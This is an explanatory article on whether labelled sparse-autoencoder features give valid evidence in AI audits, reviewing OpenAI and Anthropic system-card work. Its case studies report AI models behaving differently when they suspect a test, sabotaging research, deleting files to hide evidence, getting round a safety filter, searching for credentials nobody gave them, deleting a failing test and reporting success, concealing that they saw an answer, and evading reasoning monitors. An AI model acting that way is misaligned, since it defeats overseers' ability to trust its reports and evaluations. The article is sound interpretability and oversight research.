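# Sparse autoencoder features as audit evidence: do readable labels explain what a model does?

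## What does it mean to use a feature as evidence?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long learned list. Most features have a label, a short description such as "Arabic script" or "secrecy or discreetness". Another language model usually writes the label from examples of text that activate the feature. Developers and outside auditors cite labelled features as evidence about what happens inside a model, such as whether it recognises that it is being tested or is deceiving its user.

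An AI audit is a structured examination of a model, by its developer or an outsider, that ends in a finding about some property of the model. Black-box audits use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box audits also read or change its internals. SAE features appeal to white-box auditors partly because non-specialists can read the labels. But a label can be plausible (it reads well and fits the examples) without being faithful (it correctly describes what the feature does in the model).

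### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Because this total combines the contributions of all earlier layers and later layers work from it, it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

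Reading a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor would learn very little from seeing that neuron fire. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seem to be.

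The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if most concepts are absent most of the time, since few of them then interfere with each other.

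*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions and used a nonlinear step to filter out the noise. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Superposition is the rationale for SAEs, but it does not guarantee that a given model stores the concept an auditor cares about as one clean direction.

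### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the problem is to find the list. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = ReLU(W x + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry zⱼ is the activation of feature j, that is, how strongly the feature fires on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

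x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + b

The vector dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first term. The directions must have a fixed length, or their length must enter the penalty. Otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ to match. Some later designs drop the penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active features per token.

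A small example helps. Take activations with only two numbers and an SAE with three features, whose labels are "text about tests", "computer code" and "cooking". Their directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and b is zero. Let the encoder multiply x by each direction (the dot product), subtract 0.5, and set anything negative to zero. For x = (3, 2):

- The dot products are 3, 2 and −3.4.
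- After the subtraction and the ReLU, z = (2.5, 1.5, 0).
- The reconstruction is x̂ = 2.5 d₁ + 1.5 d₂ = (2.5, 1.5).

So the SAE describes this token as "text about tests" plus some "computer code". The reconstruction is off by 0.5 in each coordinate because, with λ = 1, this gives a lower loss than a perfect reconstruction. The squared error is 0.5 and the penalty is 4, for a total loss of 4.5. A perfect reconstruction would need z = (3, 2, 0), which has no error but a penalty of 5.

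The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and in real models it can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, was in the error term, which no feature or label describes.

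The dictionary also has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. An auditor who searches for a "sabotage" feature and finds none therefore can't conclude much.

The training objective also relies on an assumption, stated by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that good reconstruction with few active features should yield directions that match the model's own. The loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so whether the directions match has to be tested empirically.

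### Ablation and steering

The vector z shows which features fire. To test whether those features affect the output, researchers change them and run the rest of the model. Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero or a reference value and measuring how the output changes. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's decoder direction while the model runs.

Both operations can go wrong through the error term. Suppose a researcher ablates "text about tests" in the example, so that z becomes (0, 1.5, 0), and then hands the decoder's output to the next layer. The model now receives (0, 1.5) where it used to receive (3, 2). The second coordinate has moved by 0.5, although the ablated feature contributes nothing to it. That movement comes from throwing away the error term, and a careless researcher would credit it to the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues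 (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the correct edit, which adds only the difference between the new feature activations z′ and the old ones:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

This leaves e unchanged. In the example, the subtraction (3, 2) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 2) removes only the feature's contribution.

An edit can have side effects even when the researcher keeps the error term. Raising the "cooking" feature from 0 to 5 changes x to (3, 2) + 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0, −2). When the encoder runs on that vector, "text about tests" and "computer code" both drop to zero, because the three features' directions overlap. This example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions, while real models have thousands. But even in a real model, the edited vector may be one that ordinary text never produces, as Lamsiyah and colleagues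 warn. The risk grows with the size of the edit, and Templeton and colleagues typically had to push features beyond the range they had observed in ordinary text to get interesting results.

### The early work

Labelled SAE features entered language-model research in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations from a tiny one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text), none of which matched any single neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

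Auditors took notice in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature from that work responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They also found features for bugs in code, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one experiment, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set that feature to twice its maximum, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget.

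Templeton and colleagues were more careful than many later readers, who saw this as the beginning of a lie detector. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. One of their results shows why such caution is needed. When they asked the model simple questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, one of the most active features had a label about AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. A model might well draw on that concept while explaining that it is trained to be harmless, so the feature's firing alone doesn't show whether there is cause for alarm. Developers have since cited features of this sort in their safety reports.

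### Four claims

When a report cites a feature, the citation may carry any of four claims:

1. Specificity: when the feature fires, the concept in its label is present.
2. Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the feature fires.
3. Dependence: the model's output depends on the feature.
4. Explanation: that dependence accounts for the behaviour under audit.

The Arabic script feature of Bricken and colleagues shows that a feature can have good specificity but patchy sensitivity, even in about the easiest case there is. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so specificity is good if one ignores weak firing. But in a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the". A different Arabic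 feature fired in those places, so an auditor who watched only the main feature would have recorded "no Arabic" there.

A few lines of code can check whether a text contains Arabic letters, but no such check exists for "deception". Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity for their more abstract features.

Specificity and sensitivity both concern which text activates a feature, so they don't show whether the feature affects what the model does next. An SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so a feature might track a pattern in the text without having any function in the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that researchers usually discover features by observation but then use them to intervene.

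An example from Templeton and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer is Sacramento. They ablated each active feature in turn and ranked the features by how much this hurt the answer. As expected, features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers ranked highest. But the California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, and the Lakers feature the 70th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but they picked it for its clear intermediate steps, and even here the most active features were a poor guide to the cause of the answer.

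Ablation, or removing a feature, tests whether a model depends on it. Removing the Arabic feature made the small model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model did depend on that feature. A null result is harder to interpret because the model may have a second route to the same output. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature the model uses can then appear unnecessary.

Explaining a behavior takes more than a successful ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, using an example from neuroscience. If researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so someone who ran only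 that experiment would have observed a real effect but explained it wrongly.

Something similar can happen inside a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction combined two parts. The first correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output. The second could change the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carried a signal from the first part into the second, which changed the model's answer as predicted. The explanation was still false, because the model does not use that route without the edit.

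*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The ladder's three levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. The paper places machine-written labels at the lowest level, association, because a good label predicts where a feature fires on new text but does not establish the feature's causal role. Audit findings often belong at the highest level, because an auditor wants to know why the model did a particular thing on a particular occasion.

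One of the four claims can hold when another fails. A feature with poor sensitivity can still drive the output when it does fire, and steering with a badly labelled feature may work well. An auditor still needs separate evidence for each claim.

### How a report slides from firing to explanation

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests only because it detects that it is being tested. The auditor sends the model 200 dangerous requests from a standard test set, and it refuses 192. An SAE feature labeled "awareness of being evaluated" fires on 140 of the requests but rarely in ordinary conversation.

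The auditor wrote, "The evaluation-awareness feature was active on 140 of 200 test prompts." This is accurate, although calling it the "evaluation-awareness feature" assumes that the label is correct.

In the body of the report, the sentence becomes "The model was aware of the evaluation in 70% of cases," which treats the label as a state of the model. This claim requires specificity, meaning that the feature fires only when the model is aware of the evaluation, but the feature may simply fire on exam-like wording, such as numbered questions and formal instructions. The claim also requires sensitivity, because it counts the 60 prompts where the feature didn't fire as cases without awareness, even though another feature or the error term could carry the same information.

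According to the summary, "Evaluation awareness influenced the model's responses." This means that the responses depended on evaluation awareness, but nobody has yet changed anything inside the model to test this.

By the time a journalist or board member repeats the finding, it has become the claim that the model refused because it knew it was being tested. Each version changes the previous one only slightly, and the numbers are correct throughout.

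Suppose the auditor now ablates the feature correctly, keeping the error term in place, and refusals fall from 192 to 180. Suppose also that removing a random direction of the same size, a control such a test needs, leaves refusals unchanged. The model's output then depends on the feature, but removing it eliminates only 12 refusals. The other 180 remain, so the broad version of the finding loses most of its support, unless a second feature was sustaining those refusals.

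Even the 12 could have another explanation. If the feature tracks formal wording, and formal wording makes this model more cautious, the ablation would give the same result even if the model had no awareness of being tested. To separate the two explanations, the auditor would have to rewrite the prompts as casual requests with plain signs of a test and formal requests with none. The auditor could then check whether the feature depends on the wording or the signs of a test, and do the same for the refusals.

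## How have developers used features in their safety reports?

Developers have cited SAE features in research papers on models they had deliberately made worse and in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a model before release. Usually, a team first looks for unusually active features, then reads their labels, steers with some of them, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

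### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported their search for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

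The researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and used an SAE to find the features whose activation had risen most. They then steered with these features to see which ones changed how often the model gave malicious answers. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chat data, on prompts that try to get a model to break its rules by giving it a role to play. Adding its decoder direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less common. Its activation also separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones.

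The steering results are good evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature. Steering worked in both directions, and the team knew what had caused the misalignment because it had done the training itself. The evidence for the label "persona" is less direct, because Wang and colleagues picked the feature for its effect on misalignment and then described it from the text that activates it. The steering results would be the same under a different label. The label has some independent support from reasoning models that wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona in their visible reasoning.

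A team that audits a new release has no known cause to work back from. It has to start from what looks suspicious.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: which features grew during training?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include evaluations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Anthropic added them because the model often remarked, during tests of its conduct, that it seemed to be in a test, and models that make such remarks rarely misbehave. Discarding those runs and scoring the rest would work only if the model always said when it suspected a test. So the company wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and whether this made it behave better.

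Anthropic first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a saved copy of the model from partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots. It then measured each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model, and ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. Most of the test material was honeypots, invented scenarios designed to elicit bad behavior from a model, such as blackmailing an executive or destroying evidence. For comparison, Anthropic also used random training documents and ordinary chat questions.

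Four of the growing features caught its attention:

- "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes output words such as "fraud".
- "Fictional content and entities" promotes words such as "fictional".
- "Machine-generated text" fires on boilerplate and nonsense.
- "Rationalism and AI safety" fires on discussions of AI risk and on the websites that host them.

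On one set of synthetic honeypots, the "fake or suspicious content" feature grew more than any other. Anthropic measured this set on the prompts alone, which was sensible because the feature might otherwise have fired merely because the model had written that the scenario looked fake. The comparison sets also came out as one would hope, with little change on the training documents and large changes on chat questions mostly in features for chat formatting.

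However, none of the four labels mentions evaluation. Anthropic interpreted "fake or suspicious content" as "evaluation awareness", and people had replaced the machine-written labels of all four features with their own. The full rankings are also less consistent than the four highlighted features. Only two of the four are in the top ten for the synthetic honeypots. In the financial-crime scenarios, the feature that grew most was "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", and the top ten also include one for Japanese characters and one for colons in a data format. Role-play is at least a kind of fiction, and some of the others are probably noise. But it seems doubtful that someone who saw only these lists, and had not seen the model describe scenarios as tests, would have arrived at evaluation awareness.

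### Claude Sonnet 4.5: what happened when Anthropic suppressed them?

To steer the model, Anthropic next assembled 14 directions that might represent or support the recognition of tests. Ten were the decoder directions of the four SAE features above and six more, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". The other four were contrastive vectors, which need no SAE. To make one, a researcher records the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracts one set from the other.

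Anthropic then subtracted each direction at every token while the model worked through the honeypots. The company set the strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that kept the output coherent, and discarded garbled transcripts.

| Scenarios | Unmodified model voices suspicion of a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
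| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the synthetic honeypots, all 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often. Only some led to misconduct, mostly in 1–5% of cases. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. Doing this also reduced voiced suspicion, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions.

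The control shows that not all strong steering makes this model misbehave, but it shows little more than that because it used only ten random features. If a quarter of the SAE's features could cause misconduct when subtracted, ten random draws would still miss all of them about one time in eighteen (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Random features are also a weak comparison, since most of them have nothing to do with the scenario. A stricter control would use features that are just as active on the honeypots but have unrelated labels. The 8–9% figure is also the largest among 14 directions on 100 prompts, so some of it may be due to chance.

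The system card's most detailed honeypot example uses a contrastive vector rather than an SAE feature. The model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques and can delete the evidence before an inspection. The unmodified model refused to delete it and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the vector for "testing", the model deleted the files. Anthropic took this as suggestive evidence that the unmodified model had recognized the test without saying so. But it also noted that the steered model deleted the files without its usual reasoning out loud, so the steering may simply have damaged its ability to reason about the decision.

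The SAE features did better in a second experiment with 50 automated audits, in which another AI model sets up a scenario and plays everyone else in it over many turns. Suppressing any of at least two directions, including "fake or suspicious content", increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one audit, the unmodified model refused to train a system on user data marked as off limits, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In another, the unmodified model said the scenario looked like a test and declined to continue, but with the feature suppressed, it kept a mine running at full output as reports of poisoning came in from villages downstream.

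The label alone would not have predicted what happened with the user data, because a model that believes the users are real has more reason to protect their data. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, so suppressing the recognition removes the reminder. That would fit what Anthropic saw, since the model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. But Anthropic said it had not traced the mechanism.

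Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. It also stressed that the final model never behaved worse than its predecessors in these experiments. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the synthetic honeypots and over 40% of the research-sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final model, and suppressing some directions made it do worse than Sonnet 4 on the synthetic honeypots. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model's conduct in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

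### "Small but nonzero"

Steering pushes a model into states it may rarely reach by itself, so Anthropic also tested whether the features' natural variation predicts what the model does. It had to use the earlier snapshot because the final model voiced suspicion in so many runs that too few others were left to analyse. It ran each of the 100 honeypot prompts ten times and used the activations of the four original features to predict the outcome of each of the 1,000 runs.

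The features were modestly good at separating runs with voiced suspicion from runs without it. Among the runs without it, they distinguished good from bad conduct only slightly better than chance. Leaving out the model's answers weakened both results. Anthropic concluded that the features explain "a small but nonzero fraction" of the variation in voiced suspicion and in misconduct.

A feature measured only on the prompt has the same activation in all ten runs of that prompt. It can help explain why some prompts lead to more misconduct than others, but not why the model misbehaves in one run of a prompt and not another. Some of the unexplained variation therefore comes from randomness in how the model samples its words. The rest could come from other features, the SAE's error term, or causes unrelated to evaluation awareness.

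The experiments give reasonable evidence that the "fake or suspicious content" direction can affect this model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that the feature accounts for its behavior on ordinary runs. Of the four claims distinguished earlier, they reasonably support dependence but only slightly support explanation. Anthropic did not measure how often the features are active when the model is not treating content as suspicious, or inactive when it is.

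### What outside critics made of it

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt drew a harsher conclusion than Anthropic in *Sonnet 4.5's Eval Gaming Seriously Undermines Alignment Evals* (2025). They accepted that recognising tests makes the model behave better, and argued that this seriously weakens the tests as evidence of good character. They also thought that training on similar tests had probably caused the problem. The system card gives this some support, as it describes the synthetic honeypots as very similar to scenarios from the model's training.

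The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because subtracting one direction may remove only part of what the model uses to recognise a test. In that case, the model could misbehave more than it did under steering if it were fully convinced that a scenario was real.

An objection from the opposite side is that the directions might mix recognition of tests with a disposition to behave ethically. Subtracting such a direction would produce misconduct even if recognition had no influence on conduct. Anthropic raised this possibility and could not rule it out, but thought it unlikely, partly because the examples that activate the features do not suggest that the features encode ethics. That reasoning is partly circular, because the examples can't settle whether the features do only what the examples suggest.

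Some corroboration comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They found that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's activations) could separate test prompts from real-world ones. Steering with SAE features related to evaluation partially uncovered sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so the approach isn't limited to Anthropic's models, although its effect was only partial there too.

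### Claude Mythos Preview: features as an alarm

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had used features to study a suspicion it already held. Seven months later it used them to find things it had not been looking for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, describes a system for monitoring the model during training:

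1. Anthropic listed concepts of interest, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, and Anthropic used these to identify matching SAE features.
2. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. If that was above the 99th percentile of a reference set, the system flagged the transcript.
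3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed those in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. It filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

Removing clusters is important because a deception feature can fire on a news story about fraud as well as on a fraudulent act. The threshold doesn't filter out these harmless cases, because it is set so that each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set, even if nothing is wrong in any of them. With 50 features that fire independently, about 40% of such transcripts would trigger at least one flag. Deciding what a flag means therefore depends almost entirely on the later steps, in which a language model and then a person read the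 transcript.

Anthropic published examples but no hit rate, so it is hard to say how efficient the system is. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for and found files showing how its work would be graded. In another, features for "security bypass" and for stealthy snooping fired as the model got around the limits of its tools during a browser task. The conduct is visible in the transcript in both cases, and the features mainly helped people find it. A label needn't be accurate for that purpose, as long as the flags lead to more real problems than random sampling would.

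Anthropic's interpretation of a third episode depends more heavily on the feature's label. Anthropic had asked the model for a change that involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this. Anthropic acknowledged that emptying the files was a valid solution, but worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". The only evidence given for that description is that one feature fired. The feature might equally respond when the model considers a workaround or prepares to apologize.

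The same document is more careful elsewhere. In one episode, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy fired, although the text it was writing mentioned none of these. Anthropic compared the features with descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later presented the verbalizer as half of a "natural language autoencoder". The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was circumventing a check, but not that it thought doing so was wrong.

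### A feature that suppresses what it names

In one session examined in the Mythos Preview investigation, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials for signing. When the user insisted, it began to search the system for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off during the search and peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive step.

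Anthropic cut the transcript off before the search for credentials and had the model continue it many times, with this feature's direction added or subtracted at various strengths. Subtracting the direction reduced the search. Adding it also strongly reduced the search, although a reader would expect from the label that more of the feature means more unsafe behaviour.

The transcripts show that these reductions came about in different ways. When developers suppressed the feature, the model seemed not to consider the intrusive option and continued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature, at strengths well below those that make a model incoherent, led it to stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. In other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

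Anthropic thinks the feature both brings a risky action to mind and carries a sense that the action is bad. In this explanation, the first effect can dominate at low strength, making the model more likely to take the action, while at high strength the second dominates and triggers a refusal. As evidence, the company compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But even the top three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is probably more than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

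An auditor who ran only half of this experiment would be misled. Subtracting the feature suggests that it drives the unsafe behaviour and that removing it would make the model safer, while adding it suggests that it protects against the behaviour and that removing it would be reckless. The label "unsafe and risky code" may accurately describe what activates the feature, but an auditor can't use it to predict how the model's behaviour will change when the feature becomes stronger.

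The result also bears on the earlier argument about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had observed that the "fake or suspicious content" feature grew during that model's training and that suppressing it increased misconduct, and inferred that its growth was probably part of the reason misconduct had declined. When Anthropic tried to explain changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour, it found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation had shifted. These findings concern a different model and different behaviours, so they don't refute the inference about Sonnet 4.5. But they suggest that a feature's growth and steering effect together are weaker evidence for such an inference than they seemed in 2025. For some of the bad habits, Anthropic had more success with the much simpler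 method of searching the training data for the phrases and commands involved and finding examples that had rewarded them.

### What the features missed

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had instructions to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature related to self-aware rule-breaking fired during the deletion. The activation verbalizer's output also described reasoning about how a grader would judge the deletion. Signs of this reasoning appeared on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature showed it.

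Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer over the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the relevant feature. This is plausible, since even the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had gaps. But it remains uncertain because Anthropic warns that verbalizers can make things up, and it did not test whether the supposed thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

This episode bears on another case in the same system card, in which Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It then submitted the figure without disclosing this, and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic noted that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and took this to suggest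 that the search was an accident. It may well have been, but if the SAE could miss a concern with graders that appeared to last for a tenth of a transcript, the lack of concerning features during a single query is weak evidence of an accident. The evidence for the concealment is much stronger, because the model discussed it openly in its reasoning.

Anthropic no longer relied on SAE features to study evaluation awareness, the main subject of the Sonnet 4.5 investigation. It used the verbalizer and a contrastive probe to estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The model showed signs of recognition, mostly without voicing it, in 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic also steered the model by suppressing three contrastive vectors, which led to a moderate rise in misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse.

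### Do the system cards of late 2026 still cite features?

Developers still cite interpretability, but it is hard to tell how much SAE features contribute. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that "interpretability analyses" indicated the model was aware that its occasional reckless actions were transgressive. Features and verbalizers had together supported a similar statement about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not name a method in the Mythos 5 sentence. In September, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to what models had done in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

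Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic listed interpretability research among its sources of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company measured awareness that the model might not voice. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. "Readouts" could mean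 SAE features, verbalizer descriptions or both, so the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic still uses features.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism seems fair. The scoring rule requires awareness to "shape a substantive choice", which is a causal claim, but a judge that reads a transcript and some readouts has not changed anything to see what happens. On this point the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, for all its small samples, offered more.

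A simple black-box experiment measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment where it could cheat, and in 7% after a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. To study a model that suspects a test without being told or saying so, researchers still need some way to examine its internals. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its current measures are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can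 detect.

OpenAI has not clearly used its persona work in release decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting such cases requires only the model's written reasoning, which may be getting less dependable as evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 system card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

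## How are labels written and scored?

People at Anthropic wrote the labels for the four main features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigation. Labeling by hand isn't practical for an SAE with millions of features, so a language model (the explainer) usually writes the labels and a language model (the judge) scores them. The auto-interpretability score measures how well the judge can predict where a feature fires from its label.

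The method is slightly older than labelled SAE features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI also warned that a label describes a correlation between text and firing, and that this correlation may not hold on unfamiliar text. The label also leaves out how the neuron affects the output, OpenAI noted. SAE features score much better than neurons, but the same warnings apply to them.

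### From text to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for SAE features, and several later studies use its tests. It works like this:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires. Put double angle brackets around the tokens that activate it and list how strongly it fires on each.
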